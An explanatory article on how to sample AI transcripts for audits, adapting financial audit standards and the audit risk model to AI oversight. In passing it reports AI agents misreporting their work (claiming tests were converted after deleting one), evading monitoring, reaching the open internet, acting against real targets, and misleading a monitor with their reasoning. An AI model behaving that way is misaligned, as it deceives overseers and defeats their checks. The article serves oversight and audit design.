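# Statistical and Judgmental Sampling in Audits of AI Behaviour and Deployments

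## What it means to audit AI behaviour from a sample

Auditors of AI behaviour examine records of what an AI system did and judge whether it followed the rules set by its developer, its operator or a regulator. AI systems produce far more records than people can read, so auditors read a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, as financial auditors do with invoices. The reliability of those conclusions depends heavily on whether the auditor chose the sample at random or by judging where problems were likely.

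### What reviewers examine, and how little of it

Auditors usually review *transcripts*, each the stored record of what an AI system received, wrote and did in one session or run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what these records can include: the user's messages, the operator's instructions, the model's replies and written reasoning, the commands it sent to outside tools, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A chat transcript may fill a page, but an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools and decides its own next step in a loop, can produce a much longer one. In the paper's worked example, a cybersecurity test, each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

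A reviewer can also examine a single action, such as a command that deletes a file, or a whole deployment, meaning the system together with the users, tools, permissions and safeguards of one setting. Some faults are visible only at the deployment level. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology requests from May 2025 to April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The cause was a single configuration error, and someone reading an ordinary transcript from those months would have had little reason to suspect it. In what follows, a *failure* is any transcript, action or deployment that a careful reviewer would judge to break the rules under audit.

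Most reviewers work for the developer, but outsiders have started to join them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests, and independent researchers study public collections of conversations.

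Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that humans review less than 0.01% of agent activity inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs were sent for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those flagged. These figures rest on what the companies chose to publish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, including those on agent oversight.

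The most obvious reason for the gap is the labour of reviewing transcripts. Even at an optimistic ten minutes per transcript, Anthropic's weekly flags alone would occupy about 400 people full time. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of public chatbot conversations, reports that a thorough human review of a single transcript can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. Its researchers each read 100 transcripts to decide on the categories of failure, then had AI agents annotate 10,000. Financial auditors accept partial examination for a related reason. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling for listed companies, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do.

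Other AI models often review what people do not read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A *screen* is an automated check that scores items so that people review only some of them. Screens do not cover everything either. In the blog's summary of Anthropic's monitoring, coverage ranges from every item, for the reasoning output of common agent set-ups, to 0.02% for a residual class of internal traffic.

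### A service with a million sessions

All the calculations use one invented example. A company runs an AI service with 1,000,000 sessions a month, and its staff can review 600 of them. That is 0.06%, a larger share than either OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures imply. The sessions fall into three *strata*, groups of similar items that an auditor can sample separately.

| Stratum | Sessions | Failure rate | Failures |
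|---|---|---|---|
| A: agents with powerful permissions | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| B: agents with ordinary tools | 180,000 | 0.1% | 180 |
| C: plain chat | 800,000 | 0.01% | 80 |
| Whole service | 1,000,000 | 0.046% | 460 |

The rates are invented too. A real auditor would know each session's stratum from the permissions recorded in the log, but would have to find out the rest, including the rates. Fixing the true numbers in advance lets us calculate how often a given method of picking 600 sessions would lead the auditor to a right or wrong conclusion.

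### The vocabulary of sampling

Several of the terms come from financial auditing. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard, defines them, and FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the current British edition, has the same definitions.

The *population* is all the items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, which here are the month's million sessions. The *sampling frame* is the list the auditor draws the sample from, and it can omit part of the population. For example, if some employees run agents with logging switched off, those runs belong to the population but can't be sampled from the log.

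The *sampling unit* is what the audit counts as one item, such as a model call, an action, a run, a user or a deployment. The choice of unit changes the count. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. According to the blog, ten of the runs included unprompted action against real targets, with 19 distinct actions in total. Ten in 122 is a rate per run, and calculating a rate per action would require the total number of actions.

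*Statistical sampling* means selecting items by chance with known probabilities and using probability theory to evaluate the result. IAASA classes any approach that doesn't do both as non-statistical, however large the sample. For example, an auditor might use a random number generator to pick 600 session identifiers, then calculate from those sessions how high the overall failure rate could be. An item's *inclusion probability* is the chance, fixed before selection, that it enters the sample. In this example, it is 0.06% for every session. Taking every 1,666th session from a random starting point is nearly equivalent, provided that nothing in the log repeats at that interval.

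*Judgmental selection* follows the reviewer's own view of what is worth examining. For example, an engineer who remembers last month's outage might open the sessions in which an agent touched the billing database. *Risk-based selection* favours items that seem more likely to fail or do harm. It can be judgmental, as in the engineer's case, or statistical. A program could give each session in stratum A a 1-in-50 chance of selection and each session in stratum C a 1-in-8,000 chance. The sample would then be both random and risk-based, and the auditor could weight the results to represent all the sessions because both probabilities are known.

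*Haphazard selection* means picking items with no conscious pattern but without a random device, so it looks random but isn't. For example, a reviewer who scrolls through the log and clicks here and there may pass over the longest transcripts without noticing. IAASA permits haphazard selection in audit work but not as a basis for statistical sampling, because nobody can say what chance any item had of being selected.

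Two kinds of error remain. *Sampling risk* is the chance that the sample leads to a different conclusion than a review of every item would. For example, a random sample of 600 may contain none of the month's 460 failures. *Nonsampling risk* is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, usually because a reviewer misses evidence in the record. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows a session in which an agent reported, with a tick mark, that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it could not get to work. A reviewer who trusted the closing summary would pass that session. Reading more sessions lowers sampling risk but does not help a reviewer who trusts summaries. As the PCAOB points out, an auditor can examine every item and still miss a serious error.

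### Three questions a review can answer

People who say they "checked the transcripts" may have been trying to find out whether the system ever fails, how often it fails, or whether it is acceptable. A sample that works well for one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

The sensible way to find out whether any failure exists is to look where failures are likely. One confirmed case is enough to show that failures occur, without any probability theory. Finding none is much weaker evidence that none exist, which is why serious searches get large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a two-stage search for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, but Anthropic still did not find a January incident until August.

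To estimate how common failures are, an auditor needs either to examine every item in the population or to draw a sample in which each item has a known chance of selection. Searching for the worst-looking cases gives a misleading proportion because it deliberately fills the sample with failures. Zhang's study took this approach to estimating proportions, covering 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. For each of two behaviours, overselling success and evading monitoring, it found severe cases in around 2% of sessions. These rates apply to the two collections the sessions came from, a public dataset and the traffic of the research organisation Transluce. Whether they also apply to another company's agents depends on how similar those agents' work is.

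To judge whether a system is acceptable, the auditor has to set a *tolerable rate*, the highest failure rate he or she will accept, and then ask whether the sample gives enough assurance that the true rate is below it. The auditor also has to specify what the rate applies to. Suppose the company in the example tolerates failures in 0.1% of sessions. The service as a whole passes, at 0.046%, but stratum A, which holds the agents with powerful permissions, fails at ten times the tolerable rate. The decision may also not depend on a rate. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, and by the blog's account the main reason was the handful of actions in the UK institute's test.

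Even a narrower technical question can need its own sample. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set out to measure a screen's sensitivity, the share of real violations it flags. Violations were rare, so a simple random sample would have given the human graders hardly any to check the screen against. The researchers aimed instead for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Such a sample doesn't directly give the failure rate, because half of its transcripts were chosen for being flagged. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100 verified violations, and their sensitivity estimates had wide margins of error.

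Auditors should also do some exploratory reading, even though it answers none of the three questions. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking through transcripts by hand before measuring anything, choosing them at random or strategically (for example, very long transcripts, very short successes, and runs that ended in an error). This shows auditors what the records look like and what might go wrong in them. Dubois and colleagues add that exploration alone cannot establish rigorous evidence. Similarly, the PCAOB does not count looking at a few transactions to understand a business as audit sampling.

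### Two ways to spend 600 reviews

Suppose first that the company draws its 600 sessions uniformly at random from the whole million. On average, 12 come from stratum A, 108 from B and 480 from C. Each session drawn has a 0.00046 chance of being a failure, so the chance that all 600 are clean is about (1 − 0.00046)⁶⁰⁰, or 76%, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 24%. If the service had 460 failures every month and a team drew a new sample each month, the team would typically wait three or four months between finding one failure and the next.

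Now suppose that it draws all 600 at random from stratum A. The chance that every one is clean falls to about 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.2%. The team has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one failure and will find six on average. (Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read.)

Stratum A is the better place to spend the month if the aim is to learn whether anything is wrong and to collect cases to study and fix. Six failures in 600 also gives a fair estimate for A itself, where the true rate is 1%. But applying that 1% to the whole service would imply 10,000 failures a month, about 22 times the true number.

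The uniform sample covers the whole service, but 600 is too few to measure such a low rate precisely. No result the team could get would project to a number near 460, because a month with no failures in the sample projects to none in the service, and a month with one projects to about 1,667, more than three times too many.

The 600 reviews from A give the company no information about B and C, where 260 of the 460 failures are. If a faulty update raised the failure rate in B tenfold, from 180 a month to 1,800, the team reviewing A would still find its usual six failures.

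## What audit standards allow an auditor to conclude

The main rules on what financial auditors can conclude from a sample are in AS 2315, the American standard, and ISA 530, the international one. ISA 530 applies through national editions such as *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), issued by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). Neither standard binds people who review AI transcripts, but both are useful to them because they distinguish between ways of selecting items that reviewers tend to group together as "sampling".

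### What counts as a sample

ISA 530 and the PCAOB's AS 2315 both accept statistical and nonstatistical sampling. Under paragraph .03 of AS 2315, either approach can provide sufficient evidence when the auditor applies it properly. Paragraph A9 of ISA 530 leaves the choice to the auditor's judgment. New Zealand's edition of ISA 530, reissued for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, still covers both approaches (XRB, 2026).

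Under paragraph A12 of ISA 530, an auditor who uses nonstatistical sampling must still aim for a representative sample, choosing by judgment items whose characteristics are typical of the population. Under paragraph .24 of AS 2315, the auditor should likewise be able to expect the sample to be representative, so every item should have a chance of being selected. Paragraph .39 repeats this for tests of controls, which check whether staff followed a procedure such as approving each invoice. An engineer who opens only the most suspicious sessions, such as those that touched the billing database, is therefore not doing nonstatistical sampling, because the other sessions have no chance of being selected.

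Paragraph .24, which covers tests of recorded amounts, lists both haphazard and random-based selection as ways to get a representative sample. Paragraph .39 mentions only random-based selection, as "one means", and adds that the method should ideally cover the whole period under audit. XRB expects auditors who select haphazardly to avoid conscious bias, for example by not skipping items that are hard to locate. It also advises against selecting a block of neighbouring items, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. For example, a reviewer who reads every session from one afternoon may be reading 600 similar sessions from one customer's batch job.

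An auditor cannot justify a smaller sample by calling it nonstatistical. According to paragraphs .23A and .38 of AS 2315, a properly applied nonstatistical sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one, because both sizes depend on how much error the auditor can tolerate, how much they expect, and how much risk of a wrong conclusion they will accept. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, adds that there is no conceptual reason to expect more assurance from a nonstatistical sample than from a well-designed statistical sample of equal size. If a statistical plan needs 600 transcripts, an experienced reviewer cannot substitute 60 of their own choosing.

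Auditors of controls use small samples, but they also accept failure rates that would alarm most AI developers. In paragraph .34, the PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. The justification, in paragraph .35, is that a payment can be correct even when its approval is missing. Some AI failures are similar. If an agent must ask before deleting files and deletes a worthless temporary file without asking, it has broken the rule but done no harm. Deleting a customer's database is more like making a wrong payment, and few companies would accept that in 5% of sessions. In stratum A of the example service, where agents have powerful permissions, 5% would be 1,000 sessions a month.

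### From the sample to the population

An auditor who finds errors in a sample has to assume that the unread items contain errors too. Paragraph .26 of AS 2315 gives a worked example. The auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, which makes 50 items, and finds overstatements of $3,000. To project that to the population, the auditor divides it by the fraction sampled:

$3,000 ÷ (50 / 1,000) = $60,000

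The auditor then compares the projection with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error they would accept in the account. If this limit were $50,000, the projection would exceed it, even though the auditor had seen only $3,000 of errors. When the projection is below the limit, the true error could still be above it. The PCAOB considers a projection of $10,000 reasonably reassuring against a limit of $50,000, but when the projection is close to the limit, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high.

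The arithmetic is easier for failures that are either present or absent, because the sample rate is also the projected rate (ISA 530, paragraph A20). Three failures in 600 randomly chosen sessions is a rate of 0.5%, which projects to 5,000 failures in a million sessions.

Auditors can't easily dismiss a failure as a one-off. ISA 530 calls an error an *anomaly* if it is demonstrably not representative of the population, and paragraph 13 reserves the label for "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the error does not affect the remaining items. Suppose a sampled session failed because an engineer's test account had a permission that no customer has. The reviewer would have to search the log to confirm that no other session had that permission. The reviewer could then leave the failure out of the projection, but would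 still count it as one failure.

Failures may instead have something in common, such as a location or a type of transaction. Paragraph A17 suggests finding every item in the population with that feature and extending the audit to those items. This often takes little work for AI systems. If four failures all involve the same payment tool, a log query can list every session that used it.

Some selected items turn out to be unreadable. Under paragraph 11 of ISA 530, an auditor who can't examine an item, or test it in some other suitable way, must count it as an error. Paragraph .40 of AS 2315 ordinarily requires the same in tests of controls. Applied literally to AI logs, this rule could determine the result by itself, because one deleted transcript in 600 makes a failure rate of 0.17%, which is above the example company's tolerable rate of 0.1%. Paragraph .25 of AS 2315, on tests of amounts,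 is more practical. The auditor calculates the result as if the missing items were wrong, and looks for other evidence only if that would change the conclusion.

### Items examined in full and items picked for a reason

Under paragraph .21 of AS 2315, auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one so large that an error in it alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. These items are not part of the sample, so auditors add any errors found in them to the error projected from the sample, without scaling them up.

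In a case from the AICPA guide, a company has made five large purchases of fixed assets, worth $1.6 million in total, and 400 small ones, worth $400,000 in total. The auditor decides to examine all five large purchases. Suppose (these figures are invented) that those five contain $20,000 of errors and that a random sample of 40 small purchases contains $1,000. The sample projects to $10,000 of errors across all 400 small purchases, which brings the total to $30,000. An auditor who treated all 45 items as one sample of the 405 purchases would multiply $21,000 by nine and get $189,000. That calculation treats the errors in the five large purchases as representative of the unexamined small ones.

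Auditors can also select items because they look suspicious. ISA 500 is the international standard on audit evidence, and paragraph A52 of the FRC's British edition lists three ways to select items for testing: taking all of them, selecting specific items, and audit sampling. The specific items can be ones that are suspicious, unusual or "particularly risk-prone", or that have a history of error. Under paragraph A55, examining them is often efficient, but the results cannot be projected to the entire population, and the selection "does not provide audit evidence concerning the remainder of the population".

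If a reviewer reads the 50 riskiest sessions and finds nothing wrong, it is reasonable to guess that the others are probably fine too, provided the reviewer has ranked the risks correctly. But the 50 clean sessions don't test the ranking, because the reviewer has read none of the sessions ranked as safe. The review would still find nothing wrong if the problems were in sessions that nobody thought risky.

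For a team reviewing AI sessions, the rules come to this:

| How the team picks sessions | What the standards call it | Can the team project the result? | Can it measure sampling risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By random number generator, with known chances | Statistical sampling, if the team also uses probability theory to evaluate the result | Yes | Yes |
| By clicking around the log without a pattern | Nonstatistical sampling | Yes | No |
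| By opening the most suspicious sessions | Selecting specific items | No | No |
| By reading every session in a group | 100% examination | No need within the group | There is none |

### Audits of how an organisation works

Checking an AI deployment's permissions, logging and escalation procedures is closer to a management-system audit than to an audit of financial statements. A management-system audit examines whether an organisation has suitable policies and processes and follows them. The international guide to such audits is ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. One of its principles is that the use of sampling is closely related to the confidence people can place in the audit's conclusions.

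The sampling guidance in an annex to ISO's 2018 edition lets auditors choose between statistical and "judgement-based" sampling. Judgement-based sampling relies on the audit team's competence and experience. The team can consider previously identified risks, recent changes in technology and the output of monitoring, among other things. For an AI service, that might mean reading sessions from the week after a model update, or sessions that a screen has flagged. According to the annex, a drawback of judgement-based sampling is that the team can't make a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in its findings.

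ISO's 2025 draft of the new edition keeps that warning and adds that judgement-based sampling "should have some justification based on statistical sampling theory" and on the possible consequences of the risks. The draft doesn't explain what would count as a justification. An auditor could reasonably calculate how large a random sample the question would need, then give reasons for using any smaller number. This would bring ISO's approach closer to the PCAOB's rule on sample size.

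The two professions also use the word "sampling" differently. ISO's judgement-based sampling includes choosing items because of known risks, which ISA 500 calls selecting specific items and does not count as sampling. So when an audit report on an AI deployment mentions "a sample of 50 sessions", how the auditor chose the sessions matters more than how many there were. ISO's annex suggests reports could include the selection method, sample size and confidence level.

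### What audit firms have done in practice

Auditors chose samples by judgment before they used statistical methods. According to the AICPA, many early audits covered every transaction, and auditors began testing selected items as American companies grew quickly at the start of the twentieth century. In a 1955 study, several accountants each planned an audit of the same case, and there was no clear pattern in how much they thought they needed to sample. In 1962, a committee of the accountants' professional body considered whether auditing standards permitted statistical sampling at all, and concluded that they did.

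*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of the Big Four and two other international firms. For tests of controls, three firms used statistical methods and three used nonstatistical ones. For tests of amounts, the split was four to two. The policies implied control samples of 22 to 59 items, almost always assuming that the auditor would find no deviations.

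Samples that small make sense for tolerable rates of 5% to 10%. The PCAOB's example, in paragraph .41, is a sample of 60 with no deviations and a tolerable rate of 5%. Samples of this size are nearly useless for a tolerable rate of 0.1%, because if exactly one session in a thousand fails, a random sample of 59 has about a 94% chance of containing no failures.

Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection when testing controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues noted that random selection is easy in a spreadsheet, and that experiments suggest auditors may struggle to pick unbiased samples without a random method. All six firms generally required auditors to project sample errors to the population, but one expert reported that teams sometimes failed to project an error because it looked small in the sample. Another expert said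 that most auditors could not recalculate a projection by hand. One firm never allowed auditors to treat an error as an anomaly, while another let them do so without consulting anyone outside the team.

British inspectors have since found similar problems. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* covered the methods of seven large firms during the 2022/23 inspection cycle. Inspectors entered the same high-risk scenario into each firm's sample-size calculator and got similar results, from 71 to 79 items. The audit teams' own judgments were less reliable. Some teams had recorded their selection method as "Random" when they had selected items haphazardly. Teams rarely recorded why they had singled out particular items for testing, and when they gave a reason, it was usually just size. All seven firms agreed to consider making random selection the clearly preferred method in their guidance.

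### The case for judgment, and how far it applies to AI

The main argument for nonstatistical sampling is cost. In paragraph .46 of AS 2315, the PCAOB cites the expense of training auditors, designing samples that meet the statistical requirements, and selecting the items. These costs were serious when auditors worked from paper ledgers, and the standard first took effect in June 1983. An AI auditor can now select 600 session identifiers from a database with a short script. The FRC likewise notes that companies can now usually export their accounting transactions in a form that makes random selection easy. It accepts haphazard selection for some jobs, such as picking items off a warehouse floor to check against the stock list. An AI auditor might have a similar reason to use it if the logs were scattered across customers' own computers with no central list. Training and design still cost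 something, but probably little compared with the labour of reading 600 transcripts.

A better argument is that auditors have other evidence. The AICPA guide explains that a market researcher may rely on a single survey, while an auditor combines many related tests. (An appendix to AS 2315 combines them by multiplying the risks that separate checks miss an error.) The auditor also starts with a figure from the client and is generally trying to corroborate it rather than estimate something unknown. An AI company usually has no ledger of failures to corroborate, so the conclusion depends more on the sample. Complaints, automated monitors and tests before release provide other evidence, but reviewers can easily overestimate its value. In several of the audits it inspected, the FRC found that teams had overestimated the assurance from their other procedures and had therefore tested too few items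 to reach a conclusion.

The standards also allow auditors to use what they know about a client before sampling starts. The AICPA advises using any special knowledge first, for example by setting aside products that are especially prone to damage and examining all of them. Auditors can then sample whatever still needs testing. They can also divide the items into similar groups, sample each group separately, and project each group's errors before adding them up. An AI auditor who knows that agents with powerful permissions are dangerous can therefore use that knowledge without picking sessions by hand.

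The objection to judgmental methods is that nobody measures their sampling risk. Paragraph 7 of ISA 530 requires a sample large enough to reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level", but an auditor who selects haphazardly and finds no errors can't calculate whether the chance of missing a serious problem was 5% or 40%. The AICPA describes the measurement of sampling risk as the one difference between properly designed statistical and nonstatistical samples, but that difference is large when the result has to support a claim about sessions nobody has read.

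Firms have tried to bring nonstatistical sampling closer to statistical sampling by designing their nonstatistical methods to produce similar sample sizes. This does not correct bias in how items are selected. If half of all failures are in long transcripts that reviewers tend to skip, a haphazard sample will miss most of those failures whether it contains 60 sessions or 6,000. Drawing AI transcripts at random takes so little effort that auditors rarely have a good reason to accept this weakness.

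### What a small risk-based sample of transcripts supports

Suppose the safety team at the example company reads 50 of the 20,000 sessions in stratum A, chosen because an agent changed its own access settings or ran for an unusually long time, and finds five failures. Under the rules for financial audits, the team can report that the five failures occurred, investigate their causes and search for other sessions with the same features. It can't report that 10% of the stratum's sessions fail, which would mean 2,000 failures when the true number is 200. If it had found no failures, it couldn't report that the other 19,950 sessions had none.

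The team still has 550 reviews left for the month. It could draw them at random from those 19,950 sessions, which contain the remaining 195 failures. On average such a sample would include between five and six of them. Suppose it includes five. The team projects those five to the sessions it drew from and then adds the five failures it found by hand:

5 × (19,950 / 550) + 5 ≈ 186

The team's estimate of 186 failures is close to the true figure of 200. If the team had pooled everything as ten failures in 600 sessions, it would have estimated 333. The estimate of 186 is 0.93% of the stratum, about nine times the company's tolerable rate of 0.1%, so the team has good grounds to say that stratum A is not acceptable.

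That verdict covers only stratum A because, under Appendix 1 of ISA 530, auditors can project results from a stratum only to the items in it. To reach a conclusion about the whole service, the team would also need evidence about strata B and C, from further samples or another kind of test.

The team could have included the 50 risky sessions in the projection if a program had selected each one with a known probability. Financial auditors do something similar when they select invoices with a probability proportional to their value, a method that AS 2315 lists as random-based.

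## The audit risk model applied to AI oversight

Human review is rarely the only check on an AI system. The developer may also block dangerous actions and run automated screens over the logs, and a reviewer who trusts those layers can read fewer transcripts. Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how many fewer, the *audit risk model*. The AICPA adopted an early version in 1972, and the PCAOB prints a later one in the appendix to AS 2315:

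AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

### The factors and the table

Each factor is a risk between 0 and 1, and all of them concern a problem of a fixed size. That problem is a misstatement equal to the tolerable amount in a financial audit, or a failure rate equal to the tolerable rate in an AI service.

| Factor | In a financial audit | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AR, audit risk | The misstatement remains undetected after all the auditor's work | Failures reach the tolerable rate and nobody finds out |
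| IR, inherent risk | The misstatement would arise if the client had no controls | The model would fail at that rate without safeguards |
| CR, control risk | The client's controls do not prevent or detect it | The blocking safeguards let the failures through |
| AP, analytical procedures risk | Comparisons of figures and other tests miss it | The automated screens do not reveal the problem |
| TD, test of details risk | The auditor examines a sample and wrongly accepts the account | People read a sample and wrongly accept the system |

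AP and TD together make up *detection risk*, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a serious problem that exists. The auditor decides how much audit risk to accept, estimates IR, CR and AP, and works out what is left for the sample:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

A higher TD means a smaller sample, because the auditor can afford a greater chance that the sample misses the problem. The PCAOB tabulates TD for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 1, the maximum. These are some of its entries:

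| | AP 10% | AP 30% | AP 50% | AP 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR 30% | No sample needed | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| CR 50% | No sample needed | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| CR 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

Where the table shows no sample, the other layers have already reduced the risk to 5% or less. An AI company that was optimistic enough about its safeguards and screens could therefore use the formula to justify reading nothing.

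Each of these factors is the chance that a check misses the problem entirely, not the share of failing sessions it misses. Stratum A, the agents with powerful permissions, has 200 failures a month, and a screen that overlooks 30% of them will still flag about 140. Anyone who reads the flags will learn that stratum A has a problem, so AP is close to zero. An AP of 30% means a 30% chance that the screen doesn't reveal the problem at all, perhaps because it can't recognise that type of failure. The PCAOB treats control risk the same way. Control risk is 50% if the auditor believes the controls would prevent or detect misstatements of the tolerable size about half the time.

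### A worked case

Suppose the example company is auditing stratum A and sets the tolerable failure rate for this audit at 1%. It accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets IR at 1, because it does not lower its risk estimate for the model's good behaviour. It sets CR at 0.5 and AP at 0.3.

TD = 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%

About 110 randomly chosen sessions without a failure would then be enough, because 0.99¹¹⁰ is about 33%. If the company did not rely on the safeguards and the screen, TD would be 5% and it would need 299 sessions without a failure, 189 more.

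The reduction in reviews matters more at the company's usual tolerable rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the company would need 2,995 clean reviews with no reliance on the other layers, or 1,099 with the reliance just described, but it can do only 600. Setting both CR and AP at 30% would raise TD to 55% and lower the requirement to 588. A team under pressure to report a result could easily persuade itself that 30% was about right for both, and reading the 588 sessions would do little to test either figure.

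### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the factors is correct if the layers fail independently, or if each factor is measured only on what the earlier layers missed. The PCAOB's appendix is confusing on this point because it calls the risks "independent" but defines AP as the risk of missing misstatements that the client's controls have already missed, and defines TD in a similar way. On that definition, an AI company should judge its screen by how well it finds problems that have got past the safeguards. Testing it on failures that the safeguards would have blocked could make it look better than it is.

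Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) illustrates the same requirement with two firms that have identical controls but different inherent risk. An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms the same control risk, but the riskier firm should get a higher one, because the same controls are more likely to let something through when there is more to catch. Likewise, a filter that works well enough for plain chat may deserve less credit when it guards agents that can delete databases.

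Suppose the company's screen fails whenever its safeguard fails, because both rely on the purpose the agent gives for an action. The true AP is then 1, so TD falls to 10% and the company needs about 230 clean reviews. If it had stopped at 110, its audit risk would have been 17% instead of the planned 5%. If a shared cause disables the screen in only half of the cases where the safeguard fails, and the screen misses the problem in its usual 30% of the other half, AP is 65%.

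| Assumption | CR | AP | TD | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen fails independently | 50% | 30% | 33% | 110 |
| Shared cause in half of cases | 50% | 65% | 15% | 187 |
| Screen always fails with the safeguard | 50% | 100% | 10% | 230 |
| No reliance on either | 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 |

Shared causes are a realistic worry: in September 2026 Anthropic reported that a model's own reasoning had misled one of its monitors.

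The same reasoning might also mislead human reviewers. If it convinced all of them, TD would be 1 however many sessions they read, and with CR at 0.5 and AP at 1, the audit risk would be 50%. The formula omits this risk because of an assumption, stated in a footnote to the PCAOB's appendix, that the audit firm's quality controls make nonsampling risk negligible. Even reviewers who recognised half of the failures they read would need 220 clean reviews instead of 110 to reach a TD of 33%.

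Soon after the formula took its modern form, academic critics objected that its factors depend on one another. *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) reviews this literature, beginning with a 1983 critique by Cushing and Loebbecke. They argued that the quality of a client's controls affects every other factor. Weak controls tempt employees to commit fraud, which raises inherent risk. Weak controls also make comparisons with earlier figures less dependable, because those figures may be wrong too, and make the records less reliable for detailed testing. Cushing and Loebbecke warned that auditors who ignored these links could face much more risk than they had calculated, and advised them to make cautious estimates.

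AI services probably have similar links. People who want forbidden help are likely to return to a service that doesn't block them. A screen for unusual sessions may miss a fault that has lasted for months, such as Anthropic's missing biology filters, because by then the faulty sessions look normal.

Deliberate concealment would be worse. Prinsloo cites Shibano's 1990 argument that the formula suits honest errors but ignores the possibility that the client is trying to deceive the auditor. A model that hid its failures from a screen might well hide them from human readers too, since both work from the same transcript.

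There is some evidence that experienced auditors allow for dependence even though the formula does not account for it. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases and found that their assessments of inherent and control risk rose and fell together. The Journal of Accountancy's summary describes a separate set of cases in which auditors adjusted each assessment in light of earlier ones. However, when Waller examined assessments from real audits in 1993, he found no significant association, probably because auditors had mostly set control risk at the maximum. Even if auditors have this skill, they learned it by auditing companies' accounts, and it may not carry over to AI agents.

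### The Bayesian objection

Some critics think the formula gives the wrong probability. It gives the chance, before the audit starts, that a serious problem exists and every check will miss it. After a clean audit, people want to know the chance that a problem exists given that no check found one. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, points out that the two are different, though related through Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

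Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, proposed replacing the American formula with one that a Canadian study group had already recommended. In the PCAOB's letters, with P standing for IR × CR × AP × TD, it is:

Risk after a clean audit = P / (P + 1 − IR)

The denominator adds up the two ways of reaching a clean result: the misstatement was there and every check missed it, or it was never there. Leslie compared the formulas with CR at 30%, AP at 40% and TD at 25%:

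| Inherent risk | American formula | Leslie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 21% |
| 100% | 3% | 100% |

The two are close when misstatements are unlikely but diverge as misstatements become more likely. To reach a final risk of 3% with an inherent risk of 75%, an auditor using Leslie's formula would need a sample more than twice as large. The last row is logical, though it looks absurd, because an auditor who is certain that the accounts are wrong has no reason to believe a clean result. Auditors who set inherent risk at 1 are being cautious about a risk they haven't measured, and don't literally believe that a misstatement is certain.

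Leslie's formula needs to change for AI because a safeguard that blocks a failure leaves the service in an acceptable state. Kinney (1984) suggested a correction of this kind in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, counting errors caught by the controls as good outcomes. In the worked case, the safeguards hold half of the time and the results are clean. When the safeguards fail, the screen and the sample both miss the same problem one time in ten. Clean results therefore occur 55% of the time, and 5 of those 55 percentage points are cases with a serious problem, so a company that planned for a 5% risk has a risk of about 9%.

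Kinney also allowed for false alarms. If the company's screen raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where nothing was wrong, fewer of those cases would produce clean results, and the 9% would rise to 11%. If the company investigated the false alarms and dismissed them, the figure would return to about 9%.

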